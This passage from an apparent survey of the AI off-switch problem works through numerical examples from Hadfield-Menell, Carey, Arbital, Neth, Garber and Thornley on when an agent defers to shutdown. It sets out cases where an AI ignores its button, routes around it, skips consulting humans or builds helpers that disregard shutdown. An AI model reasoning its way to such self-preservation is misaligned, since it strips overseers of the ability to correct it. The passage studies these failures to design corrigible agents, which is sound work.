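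The proof uses Stein's lemma for the normal distribution, $E[(U-\mu)\pi(U)] = \sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]$, so deferring is worth $\mu E[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]$. If $\mu$ is positive, subtracting the value of acting, $\mu$, leaves $\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)] - \mu(1-E[\pi(U)])$, where $1-E[\pi(U)]$ is the chance that she switches the robot off. If $\mu$ is negative, the robot compares deferring with 0, and $\mu E[\pi(U)]$ is already the second term of the theorem.

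The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by the benefit of a human whose decisions respond to the action's value $U$. The second is the loss from letting her overrule the robot's best guess. If her decisions did not respond to $U$ at all, the first term would be 0 and the robot would gain nothing by deferring.

For example, suppose the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The human's error in judging that value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and she allows the action if it seems good to her. The first term is then about 2.4 and the second about 1.9, so the robot expects to gain about 0.5 by deferring, and it defers. If her error has a standard deviation of 15, the terms are about 1.9 and 2.9. The robot then expects to lose about 1 by deferring, so it acts.

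### Which way a wrong belief pushes

The robot's choice depends on the error rate it attributes to the human, not on her actual error rate. Take the belief of −40 to +60 again, for which deference ends at 30.8%, and consider two robots that misjudge her:

- One doubts her too much. She errs 20% of the time, but the robot thinks she errs 35% of the time, so it acts and earns 10 on average when deferring would have earned 12.8. People also lose the chance to stop it.
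- The other overrates her. She errs 35% of the time, but the robot thinks she errs 20% of the time. It defers and earns 8.9 when acting would have earned 10. People lose 1.1 on average but can still switch it off.

A designer who cares most about keeping the off switch is therefore safer with a robot that overestimates people's judgment than with one that underestimates it. When the robot expects the action to do harm, doubting the human's judgment makes it switch itself off unnecessarily.

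Overconfidence in its own estimate also makes the robot less willing to defer. Suppose the evidence supports a range of −40 to +60 for the action's utility, but the robot narrows this to −10 to +30. The mean is still 10, but the tolerance for human error falls from 30.8% to 10%, so the robot no longer defers to a human who errs 20% of the time. If it narrows the range to +5 to +15, it sees no chance that the action is harmful, so any chance of human error makes it act alone.

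Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Adding uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value, and the loss was larger when the robot had four or eight possible actions than when it had one. A robot that distrusts good evidence about a customer is worse at choosing which action to propose. The researchers conclude in Remark 2 that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

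Those errors are a matter of degree. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* covers errors in the robot's code or starting beliefs that can completely remove its incentive to defer.

The assumption of a single round matters too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, named after cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, points out that shutdown normally ends an agent's chances to act and learn later. Suppose the robot expects a further value $V$ from later jobs and loses it if the human switches it off. If she judges only the present action and never errs, deferring beats acting by $N - V\Pr(U<0)$. With the belief of −40 to +60, this is $8 - 0.4V$, so the robot stops deferring once its later work is worth more than 20, the value of only two jobs as good as it expects this one to be. A human who counted the later jobs when deciding would restore the incentive to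 defer, but she would also have to judge those jobs correctly.

### How learning removes the margin

As the robot learns what people want, its margin for deferring to a perfect human stays the same or shrinks on average. Deferring to her is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ on average however much the robot learns, while better information can improve the robot's own choice between acting and switching off and, on average, never worsens it. A particular piece of evidence may still widen the margin, for instance by revealing a danger.

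The next table shows how quickly the margin can fall as the robot learns. The robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean 10, and learning reduces its standard deviation. The last column gives the standard deviation of the human's misjudgements at which the robot stops deferring, with misjudgements modelled as in the previous normal example.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Margin with a perfect human | Constant error rate tolerated | Misjudgement tolerated |
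|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 | 22% | 33 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0000001 | about 1 in 90 million | 0.39 |

The constant error rate the robot tolerates becomes negligible long before the robot is certain. Its tolerance for misjudgement falls more slowly. Once the robot is fairly sure of its action, that tolerance is roughly $\sigma^2/\mu$, so halving the robot's uncertainty cuts it to about a quarter.

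*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the robot learn the human's preferences within the game. The human first tells the robot about some of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then replace a familiar option with a new one without asking her, keep the familiar one or let her decide. If she sometimes misjudges her options and the robot is certain of her utilities, it never defers. Uncertainty is necessary for deference here but not sufficient, because she may still err too much for deference to be worthwhile.

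In 1,000 simulated games, the robot learned the human's utilities from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of those utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and three ways of approximating that uncertainty led to similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should use methods that represent uncertainty, even approximately.

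They also add a cost for communicating with the human. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even if the human never errs, because the cost breaks the tie in Corollary 1. An uncertain robot defers to a perfect human only if the margin exceeds the cost. In the game where the robot's belief ranges from −1 to +99, any cost above 0.005 would make it act alone.

### Fully updated deference

A more serious difficulty arises if the robot can foresee what it will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's press is the only source of information about $U$. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide whether to act. Suppose the robot that believes $U$ lies between −40 and +60 can find out $U$ for itself, at a loss of 1 unit of utility. Doing so is worth 18 − 1 = 17, while deferring is worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$.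 The robot now defers only if the human errs less than about 3.8% of the time, compared with almost 31% before.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection to getting corrigibility from uncertainty about goals. Its example is an AI that believes one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. The AI begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and infers that one of the other two is correct. It can stay on and pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and let people pursue the correct one, though less capably than the AI would. When no compromise serves both functions well, the AI prefers to shut down.

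Suppose the compromise is worth 40 whichever function is correct, and people would achieve 60 after a shutdown. If those are its only options, the AI shuts down. But it could also avoid shutdown, try to learn the correct function by studying people, and then pursue it. Suppose success is worth 100, the AI succeeds with probability $q$, and it otherwise falls back on the compromise. This plan is worth $40 + 60q$, so the AI resists shutdown if $q$ is above one third.

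This matters even before the AI has finished learning. If people can predict that it will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too, and it has reason to behave that way from the start. According to Arbital, such an AI would likely be as corrigible or incorrigible as one with a fixed utility function equal to the one it would reach after seeing all the evidence.

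Designers could try to make the AI believe that it cannot learn which utility function is correct. Arbital argues that this undermines the reason to defer. The AI defers because it believes that people's actions depend on which function is correct, and that same belief lets it learn by watching them. If their behaviour fits several functions equally well and serves all of them, the AI can probably find something that serves those functions even better. If the uncertainty is unrelated to human behaviour, the AI has no reason to consult people and will maximise an average of the remaining functions.

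Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly disagree with the reply that nobody needs to switch off an AI that has learned what people want, because it will do what they want. They note that a robot may know the human's utility function exactly but lack a fact that she has, and so might choose an action she knows to be disastrous. The robot therefore has some reason to defer even after it has learned her preferences, but that reason weakens as it comes to know more of the relevant facts than she does.

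Defenders of the approach also blame the AI's starting beliefs rather than updating. They say that if those beliefs give some probability to people's true values and the AI reasons well, it will refuse shutdown only when shutdown would be bad by people's own standards. But people want a shutdown button in case the starting beliefs are wrong. Arbital accepts that starting beliefs which reliably led to the true values would make the rest of the problem much easier, but it reports that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for such beliefs had survived immediate criticism.

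Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute as one between Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Russell's group at Berkeley, CHAI. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This AI is uncertain about human preferences, but not about the part it has got wrong, so it might consult people about the colour but would have no reason to consult them about the paperclips.

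The more modest defence is that learning never finishes in practice, so uncertainty may keep AI systems correctable for a useful period. The length of that period depends on what the system remains uncertain about. The robot that assigned a 1% chance to a loss of 500 and otherwise expected a gain of 10 would defer to someone who erred up to a third of the time. If further evidence lowers that chance to 0.01%, its tolerance falls to about 0.5%, and it would no longer defer to someone who errs once in a hundred decisions.

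## Deference when the agent's model of people or of itself is wrong

The robot in the off-switch game may be unsure what an action is worth and how well the human judges it, but the game assumes that the robot has the right formula for what she wants, that hearing her answer never leaves it worse off, and that she knows every fact relevant to the choice. Designers can get any of these assumptions wrong, and the size of the error that ends deference varies greatly from one assumption to another.

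### A sign error in the reward function

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* starts from a programming mistake. A robot has a formula for a person's reward but must learn one number in it, $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows $\theta$ and tells the robot what to do, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot assumes that she picks an action at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise names the best one.

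The robot can do a safe job that is worth 1 to her, or a risky job that is worth $2 - 52\theta$. The risky job gains her 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and loses her 50 if $\theta$ is 1. A correctly built robot works out $\theta$ from her instructions and chooses well. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky job at $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot therefore values the risky job at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe job's 1. It can still learn about $\theta$ from her instructions, but no value of $\theta$ would change its choice, so it takes the risky job whatever she says.

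In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, $\theta$ is 1 and she loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She never gains more than 2, so her average is negative whatever instructions she gives.

Suppose she also has a shutdown button that works once the robot has started on the risky job but before the job has any effect. The faulty robot compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for carrying on, so it ignores the button in exactly the cases where she needs it.

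The error behind this failure is one wrong character in the code, but it is numerically large. If the robot's formula is written as $2 + k\theta$, where the true $k$ is −52, the wrong character changes $k$ by 104. A robot that knows $\theta$ is 1 disobeys the button only if its $k$ is above −2, so $k$ can be wrong by almost 50 without affecting shutdown. Wrong beliefs about $\theta$ also do little harm in this example. A robot that has the correct formula and thinks the human gives a random instruction 1% of the time would ignore a single shutdown order only if its initial probability that $\theta$ is 1 was below about 1 in 7,500, when the true probability is one half.

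The frequency of such faults also matters. A correct robot gains her 1.5 on average and a faulty one loses her 24, so with a fault rate of $f$ she expects $1.5 - 25.5f$ from using the robot. This is a net loss once $f$ exceeds about 5.9%.

The theorems that support deference assume that the robot's beliefs are right given the evidence. Carey points out that a robot with the wrong reward formula violates this assumption, and its beliefs will not converge on the truth as it learns more. He adds that a wrong starting belief or a wrong discount rate could cause similar failures.

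### Why the usual patches fail

Programmers could hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then tell every robot to do the safe job and switch off any robot that starts the risky one. She gets 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.9. The table shows this patch and three additions to it, using the payoffs in Carey's published version.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Human's average result |
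|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores the button | Negative |
| Hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but able to do the risky job by a route with no button | Takes that route | Negative |
| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the correct robot | 0 |
| As above, with a payment equal to what it expects at the button; the other route loses it 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
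| The same payment; the other route gains it 0.01 | Takes the other route | Negative |

In the third row, the faulty robot avoids the button because the human might press it by accident. In the last two rows, which apply utility indifference, a difference of 0.02 in the value of the other route decides whether the button works. Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the button is as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power.

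A payment that makes the robot exactly indifferent between the routes gives it no reason to choose one over another. Its designers could tell it to follow the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent at every point where it could shut down or change the chance of a shutdown, so it would have to follow her at all of them. Carey objects that this removes the reason for giving the robot any autonomy.

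Smitha Milli and colleagues propose another fix, which they call policy mixing. The robot obeys for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicted the human's instructions. If the model did badly, the robot keeps obeying. Carey's counterexample is a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. The human always asks for the better action, but the robot can't tell the two apart, so its predictions look perfect. After the trial it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

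Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on one module, small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, rather than on programmers having made no critical error anywhere in the robot's starting beliefs, reward function and list of actions. The module would watch for shutdown commands and override the robot's other decisions. Even if much of the rest of its programming were wrong, the robot would need to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks a CIRL system could meet these conditions, but he does not supply a design. The third row shows that a verified module is no help if the robot can arrange never to receive the command, so the incentives matter as much as the override.

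### An agent that prefers not to ask

Even a robot with the right reward formula may not choose to consult the human. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) traces the case for deference to the theorem, proved by I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never has negative expected value. The theorem holds because someone who learns something can still make the choice she would have made without it. Good assumed that she maximises expected utility, that learning changes neither her options nor her goals, and that she is certain to update by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

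Neth argues that AI systems may not satisfy these conditions. Designers might want an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do, and some rules of this kind lead agents to refuse free information because it could mislead them. In an invented example, an action is worth 10 with probability 75% and −10 otherwise. The robot can ask a human, who gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, and then decide for itself.

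An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent to asking. If she says no, the chance that the action is good falls only to two thirds, so it acts anyway. A cautious robot might value an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. It values acting without asking at $-10 + 20 \times 0.75^2 = 1.25$. After a "no" it would value acting at $-10 + 20 \times (2/3)^2$, or about −1.1, so it would switch itself off.

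Before asking, the robot therefore sees a 45% chance that asking will gain it 10, a 10% chance that it will lose 10, and a 45% chance of 0. It values this prospect at $-10 + 10 \times 0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.45^2 = 0.125$. It would rather not ask, although asking carries no penalty, because it foresees that a "no" would make it give up an action it now wants to take.

Caution ends deference only when the human's error rate is high. The same robot asks her if she errs less than about 30% of the time. If she never errs, asking is at least as good as acting in every possible case, so caution alone cannot end deference. At low error rates, a cautious robot is more likely to cause its own shutdown than to resist it. If it thinks the action has only a 10% chance of being good, it switches itself off unless she errs less than about 0.55% of the time, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would consult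 her if she errs less than 10% of the time.

According to Neth, agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers may also turn down free information. One of his referees suggested that designers could avoid such decision rules if they are dangerous. Neth replies that this would be a real loss, because many people are sensitive to risk and might want AI agents to share their attitude.

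Neth's other reason for doubting that agents will value learning applies even to strict maximisers. Exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known, and an advanced agent would know that its own updating could go wrong. He says that however small the probability of such a failure, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility requires refusing free information.

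Suppose the robot hears the human's answer and then decides for itself, with a fixed chance of misreading the answer and doing the opposite. This has the same effect as an equal chance that the human answers wrongly, so the tolerances from the off-switch game carry over. These ranged from about 31% down to one mistake in about 9,800, depending on how much harm the robot thought possible. A robot that hands the decision over completely avoids this problem, because its own reasoning plays no part after the answer.

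Good's assumption that learning does not change anyone's goals could also fail, because a robot's proposal may change what the human wants. Neth mentions the worry that the robot would then have an incentive to make the human's preferences easier to satisfy, but he sets the problem aside.

### Answers that may not reveal what she wants

Neth's second argument is that the human's answer may be misleading, even if Good's theorem holds. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always matches her real preference. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

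The arithmetic is the same as for the fallible human in the off-switch game, but Neth interprets it more broadly. Rob might mishear Alice over a noisy channel, which engineers could perhaps fix, but she might also be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically, which they cannot fix. Having Rob assume that people never send misleading signals would not help either, because an agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at many useful tasks. Neth's example is the board game Diplomacy.

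He also distinguishes asking from deferring. Suppose that 2% of answers are misleading. If Rob is bound by the answer, asking is worth 39.68, less than the 40 he gets by booking at once. If he can hear the answer and then do as he likes, he books whatever Alice says, so asking is worth exactly 40 and he still has no reason to avoid information.

A referee objected that ignoring a probably mistaken answer is sensible. Neth agrees, if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because nobody had to write down the correct reward function in advance. If deference depends on Rob's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

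A small error in a robot's starting beliefs can be enough to end deference. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 5% of the time and Rob's beliefs cover a range of 100 units. He defers if the range is −19 to +81, but not if it is −18 to +82. A robot that starts further from this boundary can tolerate a larger error. If Rob's range were −40 to +60, it would have to shift up by more than 21 units before he stopped deferring to the same Alice.

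Neth argues that even if failures to defer are rare, a single one could do irreversible damage. He adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI carries out a plan against climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be very unlikely, because he thinks misleading signals about preferences are common. His general point is that strong assumptions about an agent support guarantees of deference but may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but support much weaker guarantees.

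The dilemma most weakens claims to have proved that Rob will defer. Rob may still have ample reason to defer in many ordinary cases, but the argument doesn't show how many.

### A rational human who lacks a fact

The remaining assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. A capable AI might well have more sensors or think faster than its supervisor. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each side see only part of the situation. The AI assistant and the human want the same outcome, the human is perfectly rational, and both know the rules, so none of the failures above can occur.

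In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has either "legacy" code, which works properly only on 1.0, or "modern" code, which works properly only on 2.0. Both kinds are equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has. The table shows the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

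| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code she would be approving. On version 1.0 she expects a payoff of −1 from approving, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects +2, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the human refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest that any pair of strategies can achieve. The assistant therefore bypasses the human on legacy code, even though she is rational and they share every goal.

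Only a fairly large gap in her knowledge would cause this. Suppose she could tell which kind of code it was in a fraction $s$ of cases before she answered. Always asking would then be worth $1 + s$, while running legacy code without asking would still be worth 7/4. The assistant should therefore always ask if she can tell in more than three quarters of cases, and it starts to bypass her only when she can tell in fewer.

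Increasing the loss from running legacy code on version 2.0 does not restore deference. If the loss were 10 instead of 1, the assistant would do best to discard the code without asking. Asking about the code is never worthwhile here, whatever the loss, because the human would refuse it on the version where it works.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations already contain everything useful in the assistant's, the assistant can always defer without loss. If the assistant's observations contain everything useful in the human's, it never needs to defer. However, deference does not rise steadily as the human learns more.

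A variant of the file example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely kinds of code, A and B. Running code A on the three versions is worth +1, −2 and +3 respectively, and running code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, for an average payoff of 4/3.

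The human knows more in the second case, but the assistant consults her less. Always asking would be worth 7/6, only 1/6 less than its current policy. Since the assistant acts without asking half the time, a penalty of more than 1/3 each time would make it always ask. In the original file example, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5.

### When better communication reduces deference

A question from the assistant can carry information. In the first file example, the human knows that the code is modern because the assistant would not have asked about legacy code. If the assistant can send unlimited messages, it can report everything it sees, so this indirect signal is unnecessary. Deference then increases, and there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always asks. A limited channel can instead reduce deference.

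*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), an earlier and longer version of the work, gives an example in which the assistant sees one of three situations and the human sees one of four equally likely ones. The assistant's first two situations each have probability $p$ and the third has probability $1 - 2p$. Each table entry is the value of acting multiplied by the probability of the assistant's situation.

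| Human sees | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Second | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Third | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the assistant always asks and the human says yes only in her fourth case, for an average payoff of 30/4. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it can ask in situations 1 and 2, using the message to say which one it is in, and act without asking in situation 3. The average payoff rises to 39/4, and the assistant now asks with probability $2p$, which can be arbitrarily small. With a third message, it can tell the human which of the three situations it is in and go back to always asking.

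The proof does not account for a tie in the example. With two messages, the assistant could also ask every time, using one message for situation 1 and the other for situations 2 and 3, and the average would still be 39/4. Changing the 1 in the third column to 1.5 makes acting unasked in situation 3 strictly better, so the paper's claim is correct for that game. Changing it to 0.5 makes always asking strictly better. A small change in one payoff therefore determines whether the assistant almost always bypasses the human or never does.

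Garber and colleagues also prove that taking messages away from the human can make the assistant ask less often. The odd effects of better information remain when the human judges only by what she sees and ignores what a question implies. Giving such a human more information can even lower the average result, so an assistant allowed to choose might prefer to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses people only when this serves their shared goal is still a concern, because the shared payoff may not capture everything the person wants, as in Carey's scenario. They leave open how often cases like their examples arise outside the theory. They also prove that finding the best strategies is NP-hard in general, so a real assistant may fail to find them and behave differently.

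### Buying deference with more doubt

A defender of the off-switch game can accept most of this and make the robot less sure of itself. Rob stops deferring at a 1.2% error rate because he thinks Alice is very unlikely to dislike the hotel. If he keeps the same average of 40 but widens his range of possible values for the hotel to between −24 and +104, he defers even if Alice misleads him 5% of the time. If she misleads him 20% of the time, he defers only if the range is wider than −80 to +160.

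Extra doubt of this kind reduces expected value if the original range of −10 to +90 was right. Deferring is then worth 38.45 instead of 40 at a 5% error rate, a loss of about 4%, and 32.3 at a 20% error rate, a loss of about 19%. Almost all of the loss comes from hotels that Alice would have liked but didn't get.

A much smaller doubt can be enough if it is about the right thing. Suppose Carey's faulty robot thought that 1% of instructions were random. If it also gave a probability of about 0.4% to its own formula having the wrong sign, it would obey a shutdown order and have no reason to avoid the button. Such a small doubt would hardly affect a correctly built robot. But the programmers would have to include this particular mistake among the possibilities the robot considers, and Carey objects that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. He thinks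 reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, so programmers would have to rely on approximations, which could contain errors of their own.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also expect performance to suffer when designers require direct obedience. They propose experiments to find the balance between deference and autonomy that best limits the risk of extreme losses from a badly specified system. Too much deference could also be disastrous. In their example, an AI that runs a city's electrical grid lets a single person decide to shut it down, and many people could suffer or die as a result.

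## Lacking a preference about shutdown instead of being indifferent

Utility indifference fails when the compensation term differs from the value that would make the agent indifferent, and the robot in the off-switch game stops deferring when its beliefs about people are too inaccurate. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that doesn't depend on getting either the compensation or those beliefs right. This agent has no preference about when it is shut down, and it still has none after somebody makes one of the outcomes better.

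### Complete preferences and the knife edge

In Thornley's example, a customer lacks a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. She prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but she still lacks a preference between mint with chocolate chips and pistachio. Thornley defines preferences as patterns of choice. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose that option from the pair, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

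An agent with complete preferences cannot choose like this customer. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so any lack of preference must be indifference, and improving or worsening either option breaks indifference. If the agent were indifferent between plain mint and pistachio, it would always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

By Thornley's 2024 theorem, an agent that can influence its button and has even a slight preference for the outcome without a press reliably prevents one. An agent with the opposite preference reliably causes one. In Thorstad's restatement the theorem has six assumptions:

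1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it likes better.
4. Moving probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent makes no difference to it.
5. It plans backwards, first predicting what it would choose later.
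6. It doesn't care what it has done to the button, only what follows.

The third assumption leads most directly to the result, because interfering raises the chance of the outcome that the agent prefers.

The remaining option is an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one. But Thornley's other result, like the threshold theorems of Soares and colleagues, assumes complete preferences, and an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between the two only if it values them exactly equally. Thornley concludes that designers will rarely achieve this exact equality, so he proposes agents with incomplete preferences.

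### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. He proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A POST agent that cares about paperclips prefers a two-step life with 5 paperclips to a two-step life with 4. It has no preference between either of these and a three-step life, whether the longer life contains 5 paperclips or 5 million. A customer with no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream might still choose pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, but no change in the number of paperclips would give the agent a preference between lives of different lengths.

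Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between short and long lives need not resist shutdown at random. On his account, real agents almost always choose between lotteries, which give each possible life some probability, rather than between definite lives, and resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities. A competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind and it would accept a bet against that length on any terms. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore leave the same lengths possible, and he calls two such lotteries "same-length". If the agent also meets three further conditions, which he expects of competent agents, POST implies that it has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

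In the next step, a wheel at the ice cream shop decides which flavour a customer gets for free, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours keeps her dollar. Thornley likewise expects that competent agents won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if they have no preference between them. He adds that training should encourage this, since an agent that bribes a barista to hand over the right-hand one of two identical coffees is wasting its user's money.

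Together these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. When two actions leave the same lengths of life possible, and one gives a better result for at least one length and no worse a result for any other, the agent always takes that action, however the two affect the chance of each length. In his example, the agent can allow shutdown and make 1 paperclip if its life is short and 3 if it is long, with a 10% chance of the long life. Or it can resist, which uses up 1 paperclip in either case, leaving 0 or 2, but raises the chance of the long life to 90%. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, since 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if its life is short and 3 instead of 2 if it is long.

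Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for short lives and another for long ones, as with any investment. Thornley therefore extends it to a rule that he calls Neutrality+. The agent chooses the action $X$ with the largest value of

$$\sum_{\ell} u_\ell(X_\ell),$$

where $X_\ell$ is what the action leads to if the agent's life has length $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. The probability of each length does not appear in the sum. Such an agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes.

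For example, an agent could add \$1 to its user's bank account now, or invest and add \$3 one step later if it is still running. Summed over the two lengths, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The sum needs a common scale for lives of different lengths. Thornley would set it by training the agent to be indifferent, in the strict sense, between two particular gambles. An error in this indifference does little harm. If the agent gave short lives more than twice the weight of long ones, it would take the dollar instead of investing. But with any positive weights, it would still allow shutdown in the paperclip example, because resisting is worse for both lengths.

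### A bonus for staying on and a gain from resisting

The table shows variations on the paperclip example. Each cell in the second and third columns gives the figure for allowing shutdown, then the figure for resisting it.

| Change to the example | Expected paperclips | Sum over the two lengths | Choice under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 1.8 | 4 / 2 | Allows shutdown |
| Every long life yields 100 more | 11.2 / 91.8 | 104 / 102 | Allows shutdown |
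| Resisting uses up 0.01 instead of 1 | 1.2 / 2.79 | 4 / 3.98 | Allows shutdown |
| Resisting uses up nothing | 1.2 / 2.8 | 4 / 4 | Either, at random |
| Resisting adds 0.01 for each length | 1.2 / 2.81 | 4 / 4.02 | Resists |
| Surviving after resisting yields 10 | 1.2 / 9.0 | 4 / 10 | Resists |

A mistaken bonus for staying on never changes the choice, whatever its size, because it adds the same amount to both sums. This approach has no payment to miscalculate, whereas under utility indifference a payment error as small as the loss from interfering can be enough to start interference.

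An error in the value of the resisting action, by contrast, can change what the agent does. In the original example, the agent prefers to allow shutdown by a margin of 2 because resisting loses one paperclip at each of the two lengths. If resisting uses up only 0.01 paperclips, the margin falls to 0.02, and if it uses up none, the two actions tie. If resisting helps the agent's work even slightly, the agent resists, as Holtman's simulated agent did when interfering raised car production.

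Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. One kind of exception he discusses is what he calls accidental resistance, such as when an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

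The other exception is the table's last row, where the agent treats having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips in a long life. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power. His agent would therefore choose a feeble attempt at resistance that raises its chance of a long life from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects the effect to fade as the agent becomes more certain of its own abilities.

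This reply doesn't cover agents that create the evidence themselves. In the earlier lottery example, work was worth 100 and a ticket costing 1 had a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000. Suppose the agent can also build, at no cost, a device that presses its button whenever the ticket loses. A long life then means that the ticket won and is worth 1,099, while a short life is worth 99. The sum is 1,198, compared with 200 for doing neither. Under Neutrality+ the agent buys the ticket, builds the device and almost certainly causes its own shutdown. The device has to be reliable, because if it failed more than about once in 2,000 times, a long life would usually mean that the device had failed, not that the ticket had won.

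Like exact indifference, the proposal also fails to ensure that an agent's subordinates accept shutdown. If building machines that ignore the button saves 0.01 of work for every length of life, a neutral agent builds them, unless its preferences among lives of the same length also take into account what those machines do. A reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a 2026 paper on training such agents, concedes that POST by itself guarantees nothing here. It argues that an agent that wants helpers would probably copy itself, because copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too. It also argues that a neutral agent probably wouldn't give anything up for secrecy, so people would probably notice its attempts to create other agents.

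### Training agents to choose lengths at random

The training method is a reward function called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same environment many times in a row, and each time it can affect how long its life lasts. In round $i$ its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{m}{m_{\max}},$$

where $m$ is its score on the task, $m_{\max}$ is the best possible score for the length it chose, $k$ is the number of lengths available and $n$ is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

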